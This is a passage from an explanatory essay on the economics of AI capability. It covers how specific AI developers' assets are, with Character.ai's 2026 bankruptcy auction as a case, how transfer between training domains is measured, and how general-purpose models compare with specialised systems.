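| Model weights | Depends on the model | Slightly |
| Unwritten knowledge of staff | Partly | Partly, and the developer cannot sell it |

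*Chips* are the asset most like the airliner. The same chip can train a model on code one week and on legal documents the next, and most developers could put it to work. They may have to adapt their software first, because software written for Nvidia's chips does not run unchanged on Google's. Reuters reported in August 2023 that the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as security. That is weak evidence of the chips' resale value, because a lender may be relying mainly on the rent that customers have agreed to pay.

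Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. This is obsolescence rather than specificity, but it still makes a slow sale expensive. If a chip lost a third of its value each year, a six-month delay would cost 18% of the price. The aerospace equipment that Ramey and Shapiro studied lost about 5% a year from ageing, so the same delay would have cost between 2% and 3%.

The price would also depend on why the developer closed. Rivals would probably compete for its chips if it failed alone, but they would have chips to spare if demand for AI fell everywhere. *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms* found that creditors of companies that defaulted on their debts recovered less when the whole industry was in trouble, especially if other industries could not easily use that industry's assets.

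A *data centre* also suits any domain, and another developer could take it over. But nobody can move it, and much of its value lies in its power supply and network connections. A rival would pay much more for a site with power available immediately than for one still waiting for a connection. The cooling and layout may suit only one generation of chips, so a new owner might have to rebuild part of it.

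*Datasets* vary more. A large collection of web text is useful for almost any language model, but a rival probably has most of it already and would pay only for what was new. Annotated medical scans are far more specific to a domain, and a rival that wanted to enter that domain might pay a lot for them. The files work equally well on anyone's computers, but a licence that forbids resale or a promise to users about who will see their data can make them specific to their owner.

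A *reinforcement-learning environment* is a set of tasks and a way to score a model's attempts, such as a software project with tests that the finished code must pass. It is the most domain-specific asset in the table, because a scoring procedure for code can't grade a legal argument, even if the skill a model learns from it carries over to law. Another developer could use the environment after some work to connect it to their own systems. The environment loses value once models can solve nearly all its tasks, because they have little left to learn from it.

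*Training code* usually works equally well on different kinds of data, but it is more specific to its owner, because engineers write it around particular chips and internal tools. A rival already has working code and would mainly want the ideas. Those ideas are hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge a secret method without seeing it and may not need to pay after seeing it.

Model weights run on any suitable computers, so technically they are hardly specific to their owner. But a rival with a better model would offer almost nothing for them. The best offer would probably come from a developer slightly behind, which would pay no more than the cost of training an equivalent model. At the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimates, matching a model that cost $120 million to train would cost only about $20 million a year later. Distillation may lower this cost further.

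Because data, code and weights can be copied, a developer can license them to several firms at once, whereas the press owner has to choose between two publishers. Each licence may fetch less than an exclusive sale would, because the buyers may compete with one another.

Finally, staff have *unwritten knowledge*, such as which experiments failed and what a training run looks like before it goes wrong. Some of it concerns one domain, and some concerns the developer's own systems and would be useless elsewhere. The rest is general in Becker's sense, and the developer cannot sell it because the staff can leave. A rival would get it by hiring them, perhaps as a whole team if some of its value depends on how they work together.

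An operating AI developer is worth more than its assets would sell for separately. In Kermani and Ma's data, the median bankrupt company was worth about twice as much if it kept operating as it was if its assets were liquidated. The gap may be larger for an AI developer if its weights and code are hard to improve without the people who made them.

### The Character.ai auction

Character.ai, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its sale offers a partial check on this reasoning. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names two winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by a New York investment firm, bid over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash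 part at $24.7 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Both sales still needed court approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that investors put $150 million into the company in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation. The larger bid is about 3% of that valuation. The business changed a great deal between the investment and the bid, so the drop does not mean that its assets were 97% specific.

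| Date | Buyer | What the buyer got | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google | Leading staff and a licence to the technology | $2.7 billion |
| December 2026 | Disney | A non-exclusive licence and some legal claims | $20 million |
| December 2026 | Smirks and Pangs | App, brand, models and user accounts | Over $32 million |

The earlier deals probably explain more of the fall than anything else. The price of the Google deal, given in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026), was more than 50 times the two 2026 bids combined. Google hired the founders and some of the researchers and licensed the technology, but did not buy the company. In September 2026 Disney hired the chief executive, who took along many of the remaining technical staff. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) dates a service agreement between Disney and Character.ai to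 the same month. Some of the assets most useful to other companies had therefore already gone to them before the auction.

The business that remained was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the winning bid would have covered about four months of losses. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that advertising revenue had risen from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month, but compute alone took 45% of costs. Any buyer had to expect to cut those costs drastically or keep paying them.

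Lawsuits added to the company's problems. Families had sued over chatbots that they said had driven teenagers to self-harm and suicide, and the company settled several of these cases. Its chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But Koebler reports that the company described its business in its own filings as unsustainable even without the legal costs. The company also sought to sell its assets free of existing claims, so a buyer would have worried more about new lawsuits and the damage to the brand than about old lawsuits.

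The legal trouble did make one asset, minors' data, more specific to its owner. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general opposed the sale because the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, so records that had some value to Character.ai will have none to the buyer.

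Apart from that, specificity seems to explain only a small part of the loss. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep running the app, so its bid reflects what the business is worth in its existing use, and that value had collapsed. Competing bids more than tripled the opening offer of $10 million, which suggests that more than one owner could use the platform. Disney's bid shows that part of the technology had value even without the app and its users. Disney may have been an unusual buyer, though, since it had just hired people who knew how the technology worked.

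Specificity probably mattered more in limiting how much creditors could recover after the business failed. The News International's list of what Smirks and Pangs would acquire includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, but no chips that the company could have sold to another developer. Bidders had six weeks from the bankruptcy filing to submit offers, which left little time to find a buyer who would value the models for another purpose.

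## Measuring transfer between domains

Asset specificity measures how much value equipment loses in another use. The *transfer ratio* does a similar job for a model's skills. It compares two ways of improving a model in a target domain, starting from the same model and using the same amount of compute:

transfer ratio = (gain in the target from training on the source) ÷ (gain in the target from training on the target)

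If the ratio is 1, training on the source improves performance on the target as much as training on the target directly. If it is 0, the source training has no effect on target performance. A negative ratio means the source training makes the model worse at the target.

Suppose a developer wants to know what training on code does for law, translation and fiction. The developer makes four copies of a model, trains one on code and each of the others on one of the three target domains, then gives them the same tests. The scores here are invented:

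| Target | Score before | After training on the target | After training on code | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 50 | 60 | 53 | 0.3 |
| Translation | 70 | 75 | 70 | 0 |
| Fiction | 50 | 58 | 48 | −0.25 |

Training on code improves a model's performance in law 30% as much as legal training does. It has no effect on translation, and it lowers the model's fiction score by two points, whereas training on fiction would have raised it by eight.

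Even a low ratio can have a large effect, because one training run may affect many domains. If direct training adds ten points in any domain, and the ratio from code to each of nine other domains is 0.3, then code training adds ten points in coding and three points in each of the others, or 27 points in total outside coding.

The ratio depends on how much the model already knows and how long the training lasts, because direct training has diminishing returns. The copy trained on code may also do better at law only because it learned to follow formatting instructions. Training another copy on unrelated material would help rule that out. Code may also help law more than the reverse, so the ratio can differ by direction, unlike the task distances that economists calculate between jobs.

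The ratio is least useful when data in the target domain is scarce, which is also when developers most need transfer. A developer with only a few hundred recordings of a robot at work will soon gain almost nothing by training on them again, and dividing by a gain close to zero produces a huge and unstable number. Researchers have therefore often measured transfer in units of data instead.

### Effective data transferred

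Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, gave the first scaling law for transfer. A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as the size of the model and the amount of data. They trained some models only on Python, a programming language. They pretrained others on English text and then fine-tuned them on Python. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the English. They called this amount the *effective data transferred*, written here as *T*:

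*T* = *k* × *F*ᵅ × *N*ᵝ

*F* is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and *N* is the number of parameters (roughly, weights) in the model. The other three are constants that Hernandez and colleagues estimated from their experiments.

| Pretraining data | *k* | *α* | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other programming languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

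Take a model with 40 million parameters that has pretrained on English and has 300,000 characters of Python for fine-tuning:

*T* = 19,000 × 300,000⁰·¹⁸ × 40,000,000⁰·³⁸ ≈ 142 million

The formula estimates that the English was equivalent to about 142 million characters of Python, or 475 times as much Python as the model actually had. The measured curves for this model show a figure closer to 1,000 times, so the formula's estimate is too low by about a factor of two here. For the mixture of text and code, the formula gives 546 million characters, or about 1,800 times as much.

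A model ten times larger gets 2.4 times as much effective data (*T*) from the same pretraining. Ten times more Python data raises *T* by a factor of only 1.5, so the benefit of pretraining shrinks relative to the Python data available. The formula applies only when Python data is scarce, which the researchers defined as no more than 10% of the amount the model would need to come within about 1% of its best possible performance.

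The same experiments also show that this transfer was inefficient. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if they had trained on about 72 million characters of it, which is 0.3% of the 24 billion characters of English they had trained on.

Text from the internet contains some Python, which might have explained the result without any transfer. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If the Python already in the text had been responsible, this would have doubled the effective amount. It rose by a factor of 4.5, so most of the original effect was probably real transfer.

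A multiplier can be in the hundreds despite such a poor exchange rate because English is abundant and a model learns the most from its first examples of anything. A developer with plenty of Python would do better to train on Python. When Python was plentiful, pretraining on English made small models worse. They never caught up with models trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size could use well. The researchers called this *ossification*, as if pretraining had set the weights too firmly for them to adapt. They did not investigate whether better training settings would have prevented it, and larger models might not have the problem.

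### Later scaling laws

The 2021 formula covers a single target and leaves out the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied the amount of pretraining and fitted a formula from earlier research on images:

*L* = (*A* × *p*⁻ᵅ + *G*) × *f*⁻ᵝ + *E*

*L* is the loss in the target domain, *p* the amount of pretraining, *f* the amount of fine-tuning data, and *E* a floor that no training can lower. The constants *A*, *α* and *β* are specific to each target. More pretraining shrinks the first term in the brackets but does not change the *transfer gap*, *G*.

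Barnett did 750 fine-tuning runs on versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using five kinds of data. The transfer gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 1.31 for a statistics textbook and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of an invented world. If *f* is 1,000, near the top of the range Barnett tested, a model with unlimited pretraining would still have a loss 1.10 above the floor for the encyclopedia, but only 0.11 above it for the mathematics papers. This is expected, since no amount of ordinary text contains the biographies of people who exist only in that encyclopedia.

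However, a small gap may not mean that transfer is easy. The gap was only 0.55 for the genome of a house cat, which has little in common with the model's pretraining text. Barnett suggests that the genome had so little pattern to learn that pretraining could not help much.

Other researchers have measured many pairs of domains at once. *ATLAS* (2025) treats languages as the domains and reports how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others, using 774 training experiments on models with up to two billion parameters. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) estimates an explicit exchange rate, *τ*, for each direction between two domains:

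effective data = data from the target + *τ* × data from the source

If *τ* is 0.25, then 600 scans of the target kind and 400 of another kind are worth 700 scans of the target kind. Developers can use estimates like these to decide what to train on. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the 2021 formula for that purpose.

The exchange rate may not be constant. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) compares models with different mixtures of pretraining data on HumanEval, a coding test. Models trained without mathematics or code improved more slowly as total data grew. If mathematics data makes all later training more productive, its value increases with scale, and small experiments will underestimate it.

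Measured transfer also depends on how long models train on the target domain. In *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026), language models that first trained on a source domain initially improved faster with additional target data, provided that the source dataset grew too. This advantage shrank when the models trained on the target for longer. Two laboratories could therefore measure different amounts of transfer between the same domains only because one stopped training earlier.

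All these laws describe pretraining and fine-tuning, mostly in models far smaller than the leading ones. They do not cover reinforcement learning, which requires separate experiments.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

Outsiders cannot retrain the leading models, but they can compare the models' published scores. If improvement spreads widely between domains, models that do well on one test should tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI ranked models on a set of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

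*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could account for correlations like these. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single quantity, *g*, lay behind people's scores on many different mental tests. Applied to AI models, the simplest version is

*sᵢⱼ* = *λⱼgᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*

where *sᵢⱼ* is the score of model *i* on test *j*, after rescaling each test to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. *gᵢ* is the model's position on the general factor, *λⱼ* is the test's *loading*, or how strongly it depends on that factor, and *eᵢⱼ* is everything else. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, and two tests should correlate by the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If the tests correlate in ways that one factor cannot explain, the analyst adds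 another.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied this method to 156 models and 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. By comparison, the leading component in human tests typically accounts for 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

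Other analysts find more factors, partly because they use different tests and different rules for when to stop adding factors. Haznitrama and colleagues kept only factors larger than random data would produce. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied looser criteria, including a target of explaining 85% of the variance, to 60 models and 44 tasks. They found eight factors, among them long-document comprehension, instruction following and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with almost identical ratings from human users, 1322 and 1316, had quite different profiles across the eight factors.

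These factors often cut across subjects. A mathematics test shared a factor with a test involving faithful summaries, apparently because both reward exactness. Two question-answering tests fell on different factors because one requires difficult physics and the other mostly requires finding evidence in a text. Skills may therefore transfer in patterns that do not match the usual domain names.

Even when one factor dominates, the others can be informative, though for most purposes a single number loses fairly little. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed the 96 versions of leading models that had scores on all of 12 benchmarks. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Zhu then predicted scores on each of four tests of economically useful work from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average explained 77% of the variance in those scores,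 and three factors explained 81%. When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, however, the average did better than the three factors.

### What the factor measures

A factor summarizes correlations and need not correspond to any one ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it may largely be a proxy for model size. In scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and size explained nearly half of the differences between models on that factor. After Kearns removed the estimated effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the pattern.

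Kearns also built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and each score follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases. In this model, two factors of similar importance replace the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. A version with the same curve but no role for size produced almost the same split, so the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because of the new curve rather than the adjustment for size. AI capability therefore looks more or less general depending partly on the curve a researcher chooses to relate scores to ability.

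Most leading developers do not disclose the size of their models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The date explained about half of the differences between models on the main factor. Adjusting every benchmark for it reduced that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the data were also compatible with no reduction. Newer models really are better, so this is not a reason to dismiss the factor. But when researchers test models from many years, almost all benchmarks will correlate with one another, because a model from 2019 is bad at nearly everything.

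Looking at shorter periods reduces this problem but leaves few models to study. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 92% of the variance in four tests among eight models from 2023 and early 2024. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared, one component accounted for only 64%. This might mean that models had begun to specialise, but a group of four is weak evidence.

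Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for a century. Spearman thought that a single mental capacity caused the correlations between test scores. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that they would also arise if each test drew on many small abilities, some of them shared with other tests. A more recent theory, *mutualism*, holds that abilities such as reading and vocabulary strengthen each other as they develop. In an AI model, that would be transfer. A general factor might therefore result from transfer, but it could also have other causes.

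### Common cause or transfer

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires completely separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

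A simple calculation shows how similar they could look. Suppose that training in one domain never helps in any other, so every transfer ratio is zero. Each developer buys data for every domain, and richer developers buy more of all of it. A model's score in a domain is the sum of two parts: one that reflects the developer's overall budget and is the same in every domain, and one that reflects luck in that domain alone. Let the budget part have a variance of 3 across developers and the luck part a variance of 1. The correlation between any two domains is then

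3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75

One factor would account for 75% of the variance, and every test would have a loading of √0.75, or about 0.87. This general factor would be as large as the one Haznitrama and colleagues found, even though there was no transfer.

The budget is a *common cause* of the scores. A larger model or better pretraining can also be a common cause, but the costs differ. Better pretraining may improve a hundred domains for one payment, whereas developers who buy data separately for each domain have to pay a hundred times. A domain that nobody pays for doesn't improve.

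Correlations can also miss real transfer. Suppose code training substantially improves legal skill, but all developers do the same amount of it and differ only in how much legal data they buy. The code training raises every model's law score equally, so it doesn't affect the correlation, which depends only on differences between models.

Cases in which a developer has concentrated on one domain are more revealing. The main component of Epoch AI's benchmark data accounted for about half of the variance, and the next component was barely distinguishable from noise. But models that scored high on this second component were good at *agentic* tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions on a computer, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude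 overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms part of this pattern with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general score in mathematics.

Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Even this may be too strong a conclusion, because the general index combines many domains, so a model that scores above it in one domain will tend to score below it in others. Coding practice may have improved Claude's mathematics considerably while other developers improved their models' mathematics even more by training on it directly. Testing this would require comparing Claude with a version trained without the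 coding practice.

Tests of skills that developers had no reason to train also offer some evidence of transfer. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes puzzles from an undisclosed game. AI systems have improved at them, although developers probably did not train on the game. On MirrorCode, where systems must build large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. These results are hard to explain if every improvement requires separate training, but puzzles and programming are fairly close to what developers do train on.

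Other skills seem less connected. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual pattern test like those psychologists use to measure abstract reasoning in people. The models' scores barely correlated (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher. Still, a model's benchmark average may poorly predict abilities that standard benchmarks don't test.

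### Jagged profiles

A model's abilities can be uneven even when there is a large general factor. Many models have a *jagged* profile, meaning they are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, including tasks that people would consider similar. In a memory test by Haznitrama and colleagues, for example, a model had to search a grid of boxes for hidden tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the grid only as an image and 0.99 when it was also given a text description of the grid.

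Factor analysis does not detect this unevenness because it considers only the differences between models. Rescaling each test to the same mean removes any information about which tests are hard for all of them. Suppose that three generations of a model have these scores, and that a competent person would get 80 on each test:

| Model | Coding | Law | Robot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 70 | 40 | 5 |
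| Second generation | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Third generation | 90 | 60 | 15 |

Scores on every pair of tests have a correlation of 1, so a single factor explains all of the variance. Yet the newest model is better than a person at coding and almost useless at controlling a robot. The gap between the two scores has grown from 65 points to 75.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains how progress can be general while the profile stays jagged. Gans places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answer at certain points and has to estimate the answers in between. The correct answer varies randomly along the line, so estimates become less reliable further from a known point. For a task at distance *a* from the nearest known point on one side and *b* from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

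error = *ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

This is a simple form of transfer, in which knowledge helps with nearby tasks and does little for distant ones.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose that the spans between them alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is

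0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Users encounter a model's weak areas more often than a count of those areas would suggest, because wider gaps between its strong areas contain more tasks. If the strong areas are scattered at random along a line of tasks, the gap around a randomly chosen task is, on average, twice as wide as the average gap.

Now suppose a better model has twice as many pylons, so each span is half as long. The spans are now 1 and 4 metres, and the average span underfoot falls to 3.4 metres. The error in the middle of a long span falls from 2 to 1, and in the middle of a short one from 0.5 to 0.25. The model has improved everywhere by the same proportion, which would show up in benchmarks as a strong general factor. But the worst errors, in the middle of the long spans, are still four times as large as those in the middle of the short ones.

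That result depends on adding knowledge evenly, but developers can choose where to add it. If they put two new pylons in each 8-metre span and none in the 2-metre spans, the average span underfoot falls to about 2.5 metres instead of 3.4, and the longest span is 2.7 metres instead of 4. Buying data for a model's weakest domains could even out its profile in the same way, if developers can identify those domains and get suitable data. Gans's model is purely theoretical and does not estimate how large the gaps are in practice, or how far apart coding, law and robot control are for a real AI system.

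## General-purpose models compared with specialised ones

Directly comparing a general system with a specialised one can sometimes distinguish transfer from a common cause, which correlations between benchmark scores cannot do. If training in one domain does little for the others, a specialised system should beat a general one that cost the same, because its developer spends the whole budget on the tested domain. If transfer is wide, the general system should match or beat the specialised one.

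A method is general if developers can use it to train models in many domains, while a model is general-purpose if the same weights work in many domains. AlphaZero, the best-known early case, used a general method to train a separate model for each game, so none of its models was general-purpose.

### AlphaZero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these numbers to look ahead along promising lines and choose a move. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network's weights so that its probabilities better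 match the moves the search selected and its estimates better match the actual results. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and gives the network better moves to learn from.

DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design, and almost all the same settings, for each game. The chess and shogi opponents, Stockfish and Elmo, each relied on methods that programmers had refined for that game. In Go, the opponent was AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that some writers on takeoff cite as a case of sudden progress. Each match lasted 100 games.

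| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drawn | AlphaZero lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, each starting from random weights. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The training code was general, but the weights were specific to a domain. Work on Go helped DeepMind's engineers with chess, but the chess network did not build on the Go network's training. DeepMind's match results do not show whether a network that already played chess would have learned shogi faster than a new one.

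The terms were also unequal when AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish and the shogi program Elmo. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games and 64 more to train the networks. During matches, AlphaZero ran on four such chips, while Stockfish and Elmo ran on 64 processor threads. The matches show that a general method with a lot of compute could beat programs built on decades of work on a single game.

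### BloombergGPT

A test of general-purpose models needs one set of weights that works in many domains. In an early example from finance, *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model with 50 billion parameters that the financial data company Bloomberg trained for its own field. About half of the training text was financial, including news, company filings and press releases that Bloomberg had collected over many years, and the rest was general. The final training run used 512 chips for about 53 days, or roughly 650,000 of the 1.3 million chip-hours budgeted.

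Bloomberg compared BloombergGPT with three general-purpose models, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM, which had used 0.33, 0.69 and 2.24 times as much training compute. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on five public tests of financial language, while BLOOM, the best of the others, averaged 54.4. BLOOM may have benefited less than expected from its extra compute, because only a third of its training data was in English. Specialising did little harm to BloombergGPT's performance outside finance. On 23 difficult tests of general reasoning it averaged 42, slightly above GPT-NeoX and OPT and three points below BLOOM.

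The specialised model therefore did better at broadly similar cost. Li, Chan and colleagues (*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, July 2023) tried OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 on the same kinds of test, without training it further for finance. They also listed the best results from small models that researchers had trained for each test.

| Test | BloombergGPT | Best of the three similar general models | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the test |
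|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 51 | 50 | 86 | 84 |
| Tone towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 53 | 88 | 87 |
| Content of headlines about gold | 82 | 79 | 86 | 95 |
| Names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 43 | 36 | 76 | 61 |

The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses something or flags something wrongly.

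GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests, including by 33 points on questions about earnings reports. Those questions require multi-step arithmetic, which GPT-4 could have learned from almost any subject. It lost only at identifying the names of people, places and organisations, where success depends heavily on following the conventions of the people who labelled the data.

The small models did better than BloombergGPT's example might suggest, averaging 82 across the five tests against 79 for GPT-4, although each could do only one job. An older statistical method scored 83 at finding names after training on similar financial agreements, but only 17 after training on general text. A model like that is of little use even for a closely related task.

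These comparisons are imperfect. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, so the models did not always answer the same questions, and GPT-4 may have seen some of the public test data during training. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better because it was larger. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, but Epoch AI has estimated that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 85 times what Bloomberg used. The result therefore shows that a general-purpose model trained with far more compute can beat a specialised one, which could happen even if transfer is quite modest.

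### A programming contest

OpenAI made a closer comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It adapted o1, a general-purpose reasoning model, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary school students. The adapted system, o1-ioi, had extra reinforcement learning on programming problems and a hand-designed method for choosing among its answers. It wrote thousands of programs for each problem, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, and submitted the most promising ones.

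OpenAI then tested an early version of o3, a newer general-purpose model, without the hand-built selection procedure. The ratings below come from simulated contests on the website Codeforces.

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full selection procedure (o1-ioi) | 2214 |
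| o3 | 2724 |

Specialising o1 raised its Codeforces rating by 541 points, of which only 134 came from the extra training. The rating of o3 was another 510 points above that of the specialised o1. Under Codeforces' formula, a 510-point lead means finishing ahead about 95% of the time.

At the IOI itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points, a little below the median contestant. It generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and could submit 50 per problem. On the same problems, a later version of o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, after generating only about 1,000 programs for each whole problem. OpenAI did not report what either run cost. o3 had also learned to do some of what engineers had built into o1-ioi by hand. For some problems, it wrote a slow, simple program whose answers were easy to trust, then used it to check a faster one.

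Specialising o1 to produce o1-ioi helped a good deal, but general progress quickly overtook that advantage with o3. o3 also used significantly more training compute than o1, and a general-purpose model can still be trained in programming. Some of o3's lead may therefore have come from more practice at the skill OpenAI was testing, rather than from transfer.

Hand-built methods remained useful afterwards. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 contest with gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model whose weights anyone can download. They combined it with a procedure for generating, grouping and ranking programs, much like the one OpenAI had built for o1-ioi. A specialist developer can therefore start with general-purpose weights and add only what its domain needs.

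### Mathematics and historical ciphers

In mathematics, too, a general-purpose model has outscored specialised systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. A year later an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 on that year's problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes it as a "general-purpose reasoning model". Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, said in a statement posted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that the result did not come from "narrow, task-specific methodology".

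General-purpose models later produced new research results. One from OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten more results from an internal version of Astra, which was to be the company's next major product. Finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, or about $200 per problem, at the prices OpenAI charged for another of its models. This excludes the cost of training Astra and of the people who helped prepare the papers.

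In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a single unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about one in eleven. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. They took about three hours of computation on average at the level of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

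The manuscripts show that one set of weights can handle a great deal of mathematics without separate preparation for each problem. They are weaker evidence of transfer from other domains, because outsiders cannot check how much of the model's training was mathematical. Even a general-purpose model may have been trained heavily on mathematics, since the subject suits reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

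Historical ciphers are a better test of transfer because few developers would pay to train a model on Napoleonic military codes. In the autumn of 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a coded letter that one of Napoleon's generals had received in 1809. The model worked from a single blurry scan of a page in a 1969 French army journal. It transcribed the symbols and broke the code, jobs normally done by different specialists, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). Church needed to learn very little about codes or the period.

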